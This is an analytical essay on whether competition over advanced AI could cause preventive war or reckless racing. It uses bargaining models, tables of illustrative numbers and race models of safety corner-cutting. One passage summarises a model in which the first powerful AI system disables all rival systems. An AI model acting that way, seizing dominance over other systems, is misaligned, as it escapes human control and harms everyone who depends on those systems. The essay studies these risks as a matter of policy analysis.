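Long civil wars are some of the best evidence that ignorance can't fully explain war. A quarter of civil wars last ten years or more. Fearon observed that after a few years of fighting, both sides usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength, tactics and resolve. If private information were the main obstacle to a settlement, most of these long wars should have ended by then. Powell still calls the emphasis on commitment a research "bet". No theorem shows that private information cannot cause long wars, and he thinks it may well explain why many of them start.

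More information can even bring war closer. In the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly sure that he could not be satisfied. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler's demand for land in the east. Powell uses the case against models in which two fully informed sides always settle, because Britain became readier to fight as it learned more about its opponent.

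Debs and Monteiro (2014) raise the most important objection in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make. If a rival can see the investment perfectly and threatens to attack before it produces a military advantage, the government has good reason not to start. Full information then keeps the peace, because the threat of preventive war stops the shift. If the government can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion.

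Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* presents this finding alongside the standard argument, in which both states would like a guarantee but know it will be worthless once the rising state dominates. The two are compatible because the standard argument concerns shifts in power that happen whatever anyone does, while the finding concerns shifts that a government can be deterred from causing.

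AI falls somewhere between them. Developers choose to build data centres, and rivals can see the buildings. But the same data centres earn money and serve civilian customers, so the leader would lose much more by stopping than by cancelling a missile. The leader might also doubt that its rival would start a war over a commercial product. A new algorithm, which could cause the sharpest jump, is also the hardest part to see. The objection would be strongest if rivals could observe AI programmes closely and their owners could stop them at a tolerable loss, but neither is true at present.

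### Promises made before a decisive advantage

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025), Oscar Delaney applies the commitment problem to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and military partners, so it has some reason to keep its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have that reason, because nobody could punish it for breaking an earlier promise.

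In the model, a decisive advantage means that p2 is close to zero, so B's later share is whatever A chooses to give it. Delaney points out that if the owner of a superintelligence could guarantee to share the wealth and not to dominate other countries, they would find the offer very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war. Without such a guarantee, their independence would depend on the owner's goodwill.

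*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why the usual ways of making a promise believable would work badly here. A government can stake its reputation on keeping its word, but losing that reputation would have to outweigh everything it could gain by dominating its rivals. Otherwise, a government that planned to dominate could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its promise. A financial deposit could also be too small to deter it, since a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial after a burst of AI-driven growth. The government's aims could also change, because new leaders may take office or the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

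This last point goes further than Fearon's argument, which applies even if everyone's aims stay fixed. A rival could believe everything today's leaders tell it and still worry about who will hold the power in five years.

The argument's strength depends on how likely a decisive advantage is, and people disagree widely about that. Delaney puts the probability above 50 percent if one country develops superintelligence alone. A reader replying to the essay put it below 10 percent because fully disabling another country's nuclear forces would be very hard. Another reader expected foreign governments to see AI as a harmless commercial product, with its military uses appearing slowly. In that case the shift would be gradual, and the table above suggests that gradual shifts are much less dangerous.

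The decision to attack, though, depends on what the trailing side's leaders believe p2 to be. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could lead a state to attack even if no AI could carry one out. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the AI race will make war more likely. Jack Clark (2025), in issue 430 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, summarizes their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. Specialists disagree about how likely an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Burdette's work at the low end of the range and, at the high end, the work of Dan Hendrycks, who has proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

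The belief that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage makes both racing for it and attacking a rival more attractive. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a government racing for this reason must expect its rivals to see the same danger. Racing therefore raises the risk of the war that the government hoped to avoid by winning.

### How the length of the lag enters

Whether a lag is dangerous depends on how long the leader needs to turn its lead into lasting superiority. If three months are enough, a leader eight months ahead of its rival can finish five months before the rival reaches the leader's current capability. If the leader needs two years, the rival will have that capability for sixteen months before the leader finishes, and can use it to prepare.

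The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out this comparison for rival AI systems rather than states. In their model the first system disables all others if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Defence time is included because the follower has to build its defences after catching up. Suppose the leader needs ten months and the lag is eight. The follower will catch up in time, but if its defences take another three months, it will be ready in month eleven and lose. A state may be in a better position, because it may have defences that do not depend on matching the leader's AI, such as nuclear weapons, and it can start building new ones before it catches up.

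Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as random. If the lag averages ten times the attack time, and defence takes half as long as attack, one system is almost certain to end up dominant. If the lag averages half the attack time, and defence takes a tenth as long as attack, the probability is about 0.3 percent. Both results depend on numbers they chose, and they do not estimate how long a real attack would take.

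The table puts the same comparison into the model of preventive war. It assumes that the leader needs six months to turn its lead into lasting superiority, with c = 0.1 and d = 0.9 as before. The months and probabilities are invented to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured the real values.

| Lag | Trailing side's chance now | Its chance later | War now is worth | Peace is worth at most | Reason to attack? |
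|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.415 | No |
| 8 months | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 3 years | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |

With a lag of one month, the trailing side can attack but has little reason to, because it will match the leader's present capability long before the leader can use that capability to dominate it.

Near-equals face a different danger if whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each side wins 65 percent of the time if it attacks first, and a war destroys a fifth of the prize. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize to either side. Both would need at least that much to accept peace, which adds up to 1.04, more than the whole prize. Powell regards this as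 another shift in power, because a side that holds back gives its rival the chance to go first. A cyberattack that works only against an unprepared opponent could create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often large enough to cause a war by itself, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

With a lag of eight months, the trailing side can still do the leader serious harm, but it expects to lose that ability before it catches up. A preventive attack makes the most sense in this case.

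With a lag of three years, the trailing side, B, would have the most to fear but little chance of winning a war. Under the inequality, B can still get 1 − d = 0.1 from peace even if it expects nothing after this year, so it won't fight a war worth less than that. With c = 0.1, B stays at peace whenever its present chance of winning is below 0.2.

That conclusion assumes that a side far behind in AI is also militarily weak, which may be false. A country could be years behind and still have missiles able to destroy data centres, or agents able to sabotage them. If its chance of stopping the leader stayed at 0.4, it would have as strong a reason to attack with a three-year lag as with an eight-month one. The middling lag is the most dangerous only if a growing lead in AI also makes the trailing side's other weapons less effective.

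The American lead over China was roughly six months through 2026. Whether that is short or moderate depends on how long the United States would need to turn it into lasting superiority, which nobody has measured.

### The leader's temptation to strike

The leader can face the same problem if it expects its rival to catch up, because its own power is then about to decline. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.8 now and will be 0.5 once the rival has caught up. With the same c and d, war now is worth 0.7 to the leader. Peace is worth at most 0.46 under Fearon's terms and 0.64 under Powell's, so the leader has a reason to attack under both.

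This temptation also arises mainly when the lag is moderate. A leader only weeks ahead has no real superiority to use, and one that is years ahead has time to wait. In between, a leader may see a chance that will soon be gone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first powerful AI system would want to disable its rivals as soon as it could. A government may be more reluctant, especially if its rival could still destroy some of its cities. On Powell's terms, the leader would hold back if each side lost 0.2 in a war instead of 0.1, because fighting would then be worth 0.6 to the leader and peace up to 0.73.

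With full information, the leader and the trailing side cannot both expect to lose ground to the other. If neither knows which side is gaining, the trailing side may fear that the leader is about to lock in its advantage, while the leader fears that its advantage is about to disappear. Each would then have a reason to attack. Sharing the facts would remove that reason for one of them, though it might confirm the other's fears.

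### How AI-driven research could stretch a fixed lag

A lag can stay the same in months while the advantage it brings gets much larger. Suppose the leader is still eight months ahead of its rival when its AI systems become good enough to make research five times faster. In the eight months before the rival reaches that point, the leader completes research that would once have taken forty months. *Demonstrating Restraint* also notes that a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one.

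Faster research could also shorten the time the leader needs to turn its lead into lasting superiority. Work that would take 24 months at the old pace would take 4.8 months at five times the speed, so an eight-month lag that had been too short to matter would become long enough.

The calculation is much less alarming if part of the work can't be hurried. Fearon stresses in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that factories still have to build a brilliantly designed weapon, and an army then has to learn to use it. If building, testing and training took up 12 of the 24 months and couldn't be sped up, the total would fall only to 12 + 2.4 = 14.4 months. The rival would catch up more than six months before the leader was ready, which might be enough time to prepare a defence.

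If a trailing state expected research to speed up in this way, it would have a reason to act before the speed-up began, while the measured lag still looked harmless. It would have less reason to do so if it expected to catch up anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a rival who thinks the leader's advantage will be temporary needs reassurance only until the situation changes. A trailing state's temptation to attack therefore depends on how far behind it thinks it is and how fast it thinks the leader is moving.

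## The view that rivals are safer knowing less

If the trailing side's decision to attack depends on what it believes, a leader that cannot make a binding promise might keep the peace by hiding its progress. A government that only suspects its rival will soon dominate it may prefer to wait, because war is destructive and the danger may not be real. Delaney thinks shared knowledge of AI capabilities probably makes war less likely, but he concedes that learning what an adversary has achieved could also make a country more worried and raise the risk of war.

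### The suspicion threshold

Suppose, as before, that attacking now is worth 0.4 of the prize to the trailing side. The leader may or may not be about to make a leap in capability that would give it lasting superiority. Waiting is worth 0.1 to the trailing side if the leap is coming and 0.5, an even share, if it is not. If the trailing side puts the probability of a leap at q, waiting is worth

0.1q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.4q.

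This falls below 0.4 when q is above 0.25, so the trailing side attacks if it thinks a leap is more than 25 percent likely.

Now suppose that leaps come in 20 percent of cases, and that the trailing side knows this figure but nothing about its own case. Its suspicion of a leap is 20 percent, so it never attacks. With full knowledge, it would attack in the 20 percent of cases where a leap is coming, so ignorance prevents all of those wars.

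If leaps come in 30 percent of cases, a trailing side that can't tell which cases those are attacks every time, including the 70 percent in which it has nothing to fear. With full knowledge, it would attack in only 30 percent. Ignorance therefore prevents conflict only while average suspicion stays below the threshold for attacking, and a small rise past that threshold can take the probability of war from zero to one.

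This kind of peace leaves the trailing side worse off than full knowledge would. When leaps come in 20 percent of cases, waiting in ignorance is worth 0.42 to it on average, compared with 0.48 under full knowledge. It therefore has a good reason to spy, even though spying brings back the risk of war.

Some general evidence supports this view. Most models of preventive war assume that governments can see a shift in power coming. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that they estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Preventive wars still happen in this model, but less often than the older models predict, and tests on real power shifts and wars support the result. However, an AI breakthrough might have little precedent in past data, so governments could overestimate or underestimate it. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) finds that the amount of uncertainty also matters.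 In its model, a government unsure of an opposing group's military power makes an offer that guarantees peace if the uncertainty is low, but one that risks war if it is high.

### Leaks and false alarms

Real governments have partial knowledge of their rivals. Suppose half of all leaps leak out and no report is ever false. After a leak, suspicion rises to 100 percent and the trailing side attacks. If leaps occur in 30 percent of cases, hearing nothing lowers suspicion from 30 percent to about 18 percent, which is below the threshold.

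False alarms are more dangerous. Suppose an intelligence service judges correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not a leap is coming. If leaps come in 20 percent of cases, half of its warnings will be false. After each warning, the trailing side still sees a 50 percent chance of a leap, so it attacks.

| What the trailing side learns | Attacks if leaps come in 20% of cases | Attacks if leaps come in 30% of cases |
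|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Half of all leaps, with no false alarms | 10% | 15% |
| A warning system that is right 80% of the time | 32% | 38% |
| Everything | 20% | 30% |

In both columns, unreliable warnings lead to more attacks than full knowledge does. A leader that relies on its rival's ignorance is therefore also relying on the rival not to receive misleading hints.

The leader may not know whether its secrets are safe. Delaney expects that a few spies inside the leading project would give a rival a decent picture of the project's capabilities and plans. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers who had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before their discovery in 2023. A leader that hadn't detected such a breach could keep acting as though its rival knew nothing while the rival prepared an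 attack.

### When silence is bad news

A developer with no leap coming would like to prove it, because proof would remove its rival's reason to attack. But if harmless developers open their laboratories, those that stay closed look more suspicious, an effect economists call unravelling. In the example, if leaps come in 20 percent of cases, only slightly more than a quarter of the harmless developers would have to prove they are harmless for the probability that each of the others has a leap coming to pass 25 percent.

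Lindsey (2015) observes in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many easy ways to prove their strength. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. If proving strength is this easy, a rival will wonder why a silent government has not done so.

But Bismarck only had to prove that something existed, whereas an AI developer would have to prove that it did not have a better model, which could mean accounting for all its chips and experiments. AI companies also keep secrets from commercial competitors, so their silence is weak evidence of a leap. A rival would have more reason to worry if a developer that had published its results for years suddenly stopped.

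### Worst-case planning and generous offers

Some governments may attack, or at least prepare to, regardless of the average suspicion. A defence ministry that plans for the worst case acts as if q were 1. According to *Are you really in a race?*, mistaken beliefs about a rival's plans drove both the American atomic bomb project and the later build-up of long-range missiles. Both mistakes led the United States to build weapons rather than attack, so worst-case planning does not always cause war.

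Waiting for better information can also be risky. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that rivals have an incentive to act early because the point at which AI becomes decisive is hard to detect. In the example, the trailing side can get 0.4 by attacking, but only before the leap. If it can't tell when the leap will come, it may lose that option by spending a year gathering evidence.

A leader could also reveal its secret by making a generous offer to prevent an attack. Suppose it usually offers the trailing side half of the prize but suddenly offers all of it for a year. A leader that expected no leap would have no reason to do this, so the offer suggests that a leap is coming. The offer would not prevent an attack either, because the 0.1 that waiting is worth before a leap already includes the whole prize for that year.

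To keep its secret, the leader has to make its usual offer. Waiting is then worth only 0.05 to the trailing side if a leap is coming, so the threshold for attack falls from 25 to about 22 percent.

Generosity may be more reassuring if the trailing side is mainly unsure of the leader's aims. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own. If the declining state responds with limited containment, the rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Its cooperation is therefore more believable, and can prevent war even when the shift in power is large. This result depends on some rising states having compatible aims, so a trailing side that expects any dominant rival to exploit it would not be reassured.

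### Hidden arming as a cause of war

So far, leaps in the example have happened by chance, but a government may choose to attempt one because it can do so in secret. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study two states that start with no secrets, choose how much to spend on arms, and then bargain. In a large class of such models, each state has a reason to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

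In a simple version, the leader can secretly attempt a leap, and making the attempt lowers its payoff by 0.1. If the trailing side waits, the leap raises the leader's share from 0.5 to 0.9. If the trailing side attacks, the war is worth 0.4 to the leader whether or not it made the attempt. If the trailing side never attacked, the leader would always attempt the leap, which would give the trailing side a reason to attack. But if the trailing side always attacked, the leader would never make the attempt, and there would be no reason to attack.

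In the only stable result, neither side can predict what the other will do. The leader attempts the leap 25 percent of the time, which keeps the trailing side's suspicion exactly at the threshold, and the trailing side attacks 75 percent of the time.

If the trailing side could see the leader make an attempt, it would attack whenever the leader made one. The leader would get 0.3 by trying and 0.5 by not trying, so it would not try, and there would be no war. This matches Debs and Monteiro's finding that rivals can deter a military investment they can see.

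Secrecy does less harm in commercial research that the leader would do anyway, because it would not make leaps more common there. Meirowitz and Sartori's models also leave out one benefit of secrecy, which is that it makes a weapon harder for a rival to counter. CSDS (2021), a US Air Force centre that studies deterrence, reports that Sartori acknowledged this omission.

### The formal case for ambiguity

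Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show how ignorance can replace an unenforceable promise. In their model, a big power faces a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. The big power's leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always attacks; or an opportunist, who would attack an unarmed country but not a normal government that had the weapons.

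Suppose the small power would lose 100 in an attack and could deter one by spending 30 on weapons. If inspectors show that it is unarmed, the chance of an attack is 40 percent and the expected loss is 40, so it buys the weapons. If it refuses inspections, some opportunists hold back because it might be armed. If the chance of an attack then falls to 20 percent, the expected loss is only 20, and the small power does better without the weapons. The big power also prefers a neighbour without them, so both countries can gain from the refusal.

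The inspections in the model are almost free and never wrong. They do harm only because the big power can't promise not to attack a country that inspections show is unarmed. Forgoing inspections has the same effect as making that promise.

The model also explains why a small power with weapons might not reveal them. The big power fears that a few rulers are reckless and might share their weapons with terrorists. If it took proof of weapons as a sign of recklessness, even a normal ruler who had them would prefer to say nothing. Two outcomes are then stable, one in which the small power always reveals what it has and one in which it never does.

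Ambiguity still leads to some damaging mistakes, because some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed. It may also benefit the big power at the small power's expense. If the big power feared reckless rulers less, an armed government would reveal its weapons, and the ambiguity would end.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt protects a weak country because its rival thinks it might be strong. An AI leader would instead be safer if its rival thought it might *not* be about to become dominant. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country that faces both problems, with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were growing strong. Whether the country can remain ambiguous depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. A single great power might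 be both kinds of adversary to an AI leader, ready to exploit its weakness now and afraid of its strength later.

In *Information, Commitment, and War*, Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011) present a model in which learning can also prolong a war that has already begun. The model combines private information with shifting power, and a side that becomes more confident that its opponent will grow unacceptably strong demands more from the war. But Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, find that no bargaining procedure can ensure peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

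### Keeping a superintelligence project secret

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, applies the question of secrecy to an American project to build superintelligence. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. On those assumptions, it argues, the United States could race without a serious risk of great-power war only if at least one of three things were true:

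- Its nuclear-armed rivals had not realised how important superintelligence would be.
- It could mislead them about how far its project had got.
- China thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race that it would not risk an attack.

Katzke and Futerman find none of these promising. If rivals were unaware of the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. If China thought it might win, the race would have to be so close that nearly all AI resources went into building superintelligence. The leader would then have no spare time to work on safety, and many supporters of racing want a lead in order to have that time.

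They think the remaining option, secrecy, is also unlikely to work. A rival could monitor the project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. It might also steal the model. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Extreme security might put off talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places, leaving the project more exposed to a single attack.

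This evidence shows that a rival would probably discover a large project, but not that the rival would know how close the project was to success. Discovery might therefore make the rival more suspicious while leaving it uncertain. Katzke and Futerman also note that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

### What the leader would have to hide

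A leader can keep its methods secret without hiding how capable its models are. Doing so may increase the danger of an attack, because a trailing side that knows it is behind and cannot copy the leader has fewer peaceful ways to catch up. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which rivals keep pace if they can steal American research, and may attack if they cannot.

The argument for ignorance mainly requires the leader to hide how capable its models are. It could withhold its best models and test results, but it would give up revenue from those models, and rivals might read the delay as bad news. Hiding capability would also affect how carefully competitors work. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this alongside the risk of an accident.

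Hiding a whole project would keep suspicion lowest, but it is also the hardest secret to keep. If the secret came out, the rival would learn that the leader had a large project and had worked hard to hide it. Suspicion could then rise faster than if the project had been public from the start.

These choices can conflict with other ways to prevent an attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists concealing AI facilities as one way to make an attack less likely to succeed, and openness as one way to reassure a rival. A government could perhaps publish its overall progress while hiding the location of its most important equipment, but the more it hides, the less its openness will reassure a rival.

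Research on conventional defence offers some support for such a mixture. CSDS describes work by Vicki Bier and colleagues, who found that partial secrecy can deter better than either full disclosure or complete secrecy. They recommend revealing information that shows strength, such as overall spending, but not details that an attacker could exploit. However, their advice is for a defender that wants to look strong, and an AI leader might be attacked because it looks too strong.

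### How much leaders should know about AI

A government may also be ignorant of what advanced AI could do, whoever builds it. Clark describes a trap for people who work on AI policy, who can either tell leaders how much powerful AI might change the world or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. He writes that most people would call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he doesn't think that settles the matter. Informing them carries a risk because, as Burdette and Demelash found, leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to order a preventive attack.

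In the example, this kind of ignorance changes how much the trailing side expects to lose from a rival's leap, rather than how likely it thinks a leap is. If its leaders expect to keep 0.35 of the prize after a leap instead of 0.1, they will attack only when they think a leap is more than two thirds likely. Even if they were almost sure that a rival was about to pull ahead, they could still have little reason to fight.

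Telling leaders more would not necessarily alarm them. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that advanced AI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers difficult, and that leaders who accept this would have little reason for secrecy or preventive war. If so, accurate information would calm them. Clark's dilemma is hardest to escape if AI really would be decisive, because the truth would then give leaders a reason to attack.

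*AI takeoff and nuclear war* recommends making the basic strategic situation common knowledge among decision-makers. Alongside this, it recommends trying to show that all sides could gain from AI, and making meaningful commitments to share the power it brings. If rivals believed those commitments, they would have less to fear from a leap. Without the commitments, common knowledge of the situation could make an attack more likely.

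Saying nothing is also risky, because leaders who have heard little about advanced AI might learn what it can do from a rival's demonstration, when they would have less time to think and few agreements in place. It is probably too late to keep the American and Chinese governments unaware anyway, since they have already agreed to talks on "super intelligence".

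## How knowing the gap affects safety in a race

How carefully a developer works can also depend on whether it knows how far ahead or behind a rival is. Race models study this effect, and the danger in them is an accident rather than an attack. Several teams compete to build a powerful technology first, and each can go faster by doing less safety work. If the winner has done too little, an accident harms everyone.

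### A model in which teams can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model. Each team has a random capability x, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its performance is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

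A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the other teams each get 1 − η, where η is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at an enmity of 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

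The number μ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a team's performance by 1, which is rarely enough for the weaker team to win when μ is 10. When μ is 0.5, either team can beat the other by taking enough risk.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most about s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − η)s. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/η, so the leader chooses

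s = min(1, Δ/η).

With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.3, the follower could beat a leader that took every precaution by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to the follower, against 0.1 from losing. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.33. To win, the follower would then have to go below 0.033, which would make winning worth less than the 0.033 it gets by losing, so it doesn't try. The leader wins, but at that safety level it causes a disaster two times out of three.

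### Why a close race is the dangerous one

With a lead of 0.9 or more, the same leader could take every precaution and still win. With a lead of 0.1, it would cut its safety to 0.11. The follower never overtakes in either case, but with the smaller lead, the leader gives up safety to prevent that.

One unit of capability makes up for the delay that complete safety would cause, so these leads can be converted into months. If complete safety would take eight months, a six-month lead is worth 0.75 units, and at an enmity of 0.9 the risk of disaster is about 17 percent. With a three-week lead, it is about 90 percent. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, and companies may be less hostile to each other than this. But even at an enmity of 0.3, the risk with a three-week lead would be about 70 percent.

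In a race, the shortest lag is the most dangerous, which is not true of preventive war. In the earlier example, a trailing side had little reason to attack when it was one month behind but a strong reason when it was eight months behind. A leader that stretched its lead from one month to eight could therefore make an accident less likely and an attack more likely. Accidents may also be a greater danger in the race between American companies, where first place can change within weeks, than in the race between the United States and China.

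Lower enmity also makes the leader safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues analyse a pledge by AI companies to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If a company pledges a share τ, and the companies consider the donations a fraction w as bad as a disaster, their enmity in effect shrinks to

η(1 − τ) / (1 − τw).

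With τ at 0.5 and w at 0.2, an enmity of 0.9 falls to 0.5. A leader ahead by 0.3 would then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.33. But the pledge still faces the commitment problem, because it works only if the companies expect the winner to keep it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### Risk under three levels of knowledge

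Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In the public case, every team knows every capability, and the leader follows the rule above. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. A strong team will probably be ahead, so it can afford more safety, and with two teams each chooses

s = min(1, x/(1 + η)).

In the third case, teams don't even know their own capabilities. With two teams, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its payoff by sη. But the cut also lowers its payoff by ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2η), so both teams choose that level, or complete safety if μ/(2η) is more than 1.

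To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that chance might assign. For two teams, when μ is at least 1 + η, the risk of disaster is

- η/μ − η²/(3μ²) if all capabilities are public,
- (1 + η)²/(3μ²) if each team knows only its own,
- zero if nobody knows anything.

At an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 3, these are 27 percent, 13 percent and zero. The table adds other cases, including some with a smaller μ or more teams, for which the paper gives separate formulas.

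| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 33% | 46% | 51% |

Two races show how knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower safety. In the first, with μ at 3 and enmity at 0.9, the teams have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.4. If each team knows only its own capability, both are confident enough to take every precaution. If they learn how close they are, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.11. In the second race, the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.05. If the leader knows only its own capability, it worries that it is behind and chooses a safety level of 0.53. If it learns that it is far ahead, it can take every precaution.

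At these values, making capabilities public does more harm than good on average. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety in 51 percent of races, and in those races the average risk is 53 percent. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner cuts safety in 40 percent of races, at an average risk of 33 percent.

The difference grows as capability becomes more important. If μ rises from 3 to 6, the risk falls to 14 percent with public information but to 3 percent with private information. Public information is dangerous whenever the two teams are close, however capable they are, while private information is dangerous only when both are weak, since otherwise the winner is a strong team that felt safe enough to be careful.

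Private information is riskier when enmity and μ are both low, as the third row of the table shows. A less hostile follower is easier to discourage, so even a small lead, if known, lets the leader be careful.

More teams make the race more dangerous when all capabilities are public and when no team knows even its own. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to have low capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ (the importance of capability) of 6, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

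The zero in the table applies only if developers don't know how capable they are themselves, so it isn't a case for hiding a project from rivals. Armstrong and colleagues thought this condition was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard advanced AI would be. Developers today test their models constantly, so the choice between 13 and 27 percent is more relevant. Even in that case, Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals would need for an agreement.

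### When a small edge does not decide the race

In this model, the team with the highest performance always wins, however narrow its edge. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add it to a race between two states. If state i has performance ki and state j has performance kj, state i wins with probability

e^(m·ki) / (e^(m·ki) + e^(m·kj)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. As m grows, the race approaches the original model, where the better performer is certain to win.

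Suppose two states are exactly level and one gives up 0.1 of its safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52 percent if m, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, to 65 percent if m is 6, and to 88 percent if m is 20. A state that can gain only two percentage points has little reason to accept the extra danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk never falls as the race becomes more decisive in the private case and when nobody knows anything. In the public case, risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one decided mostly by luck, though their simulations show it falling slightly once m passes about 20.

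As before, disclosing the gap makes states compete less if they are far apart and cut corners if they are close. Decisiveness, m, determines which effect is larger. Rivals that know they are close take great risks only because a tiny edge wins, so they become much more careful as m falls. When information is private, much of the danger comes from weak states that fear they are behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as m falls.

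In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the two effects balance at m = 6. Public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above it. They illustrate both effects with Cold War races for missiles and satellites.

For extremely decisive races, they also give the value of μ above which public information is riskier. The journal version prints the condition as

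μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²) / (3η).

The cube appears to be a misprint. Comparing the two risk formulas above gives a square instead:

μ > ((1 + η)² + η²) / (3η).

At an enmity of 0.9, the threshold is 2.84 with the cube and 1.64 with the square. A μ of 2 lies between them, so it can serve as a test. At that value, the risk is 38 percent with public information and 30 percent with private information, so public information is already riskier.

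The square doesn't give the exact threshold at this enmity either, because the formula for private risk applies only when μ is at least 1.9. For smaller values, the private risk is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)), and the public and private risks are equal at a μ of about 1.44, the value in the main example. So in that example, public information is riskier once m passes 6, but the difference shrinks to almost nothing as m becomes very large. Secrecy would make a bigger difference at a μ of 3, where it halves the risk in an extremely decisive race.

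### How decisive the AI race is

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand. They therefore favour openness early in a race and secrecy near the end.

By that standard, the AI race may already be fairly decisive. Brundage writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that over the past decade developers learned they could dependably build better systems by training large neural networks with more computing power and data. A developer that knows this can roughly predict how much extra resources will improve its systems. But American companies have taken first place from each other within weeks, so a small lead has not yet won any of them a lasting victory. A small lead could still become decisive if one company's systems began to speed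 up its research.

Developers would also find it hard to be open early in the race and secretive near the end. They can stop publishing, but their rivals will remember what they have already learned about staff, methods and rates of progress. A sudden silence near the end could also alarm those rivals (see the earlier discussion of ambiguity).

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both sides know m and agree on it, but they point out that a state that considers the race a matter of luck might still cut corners if it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. A government could therefore make the race more dangerous by convincing its rivals that a small lead will decide it, even if this isn't true.

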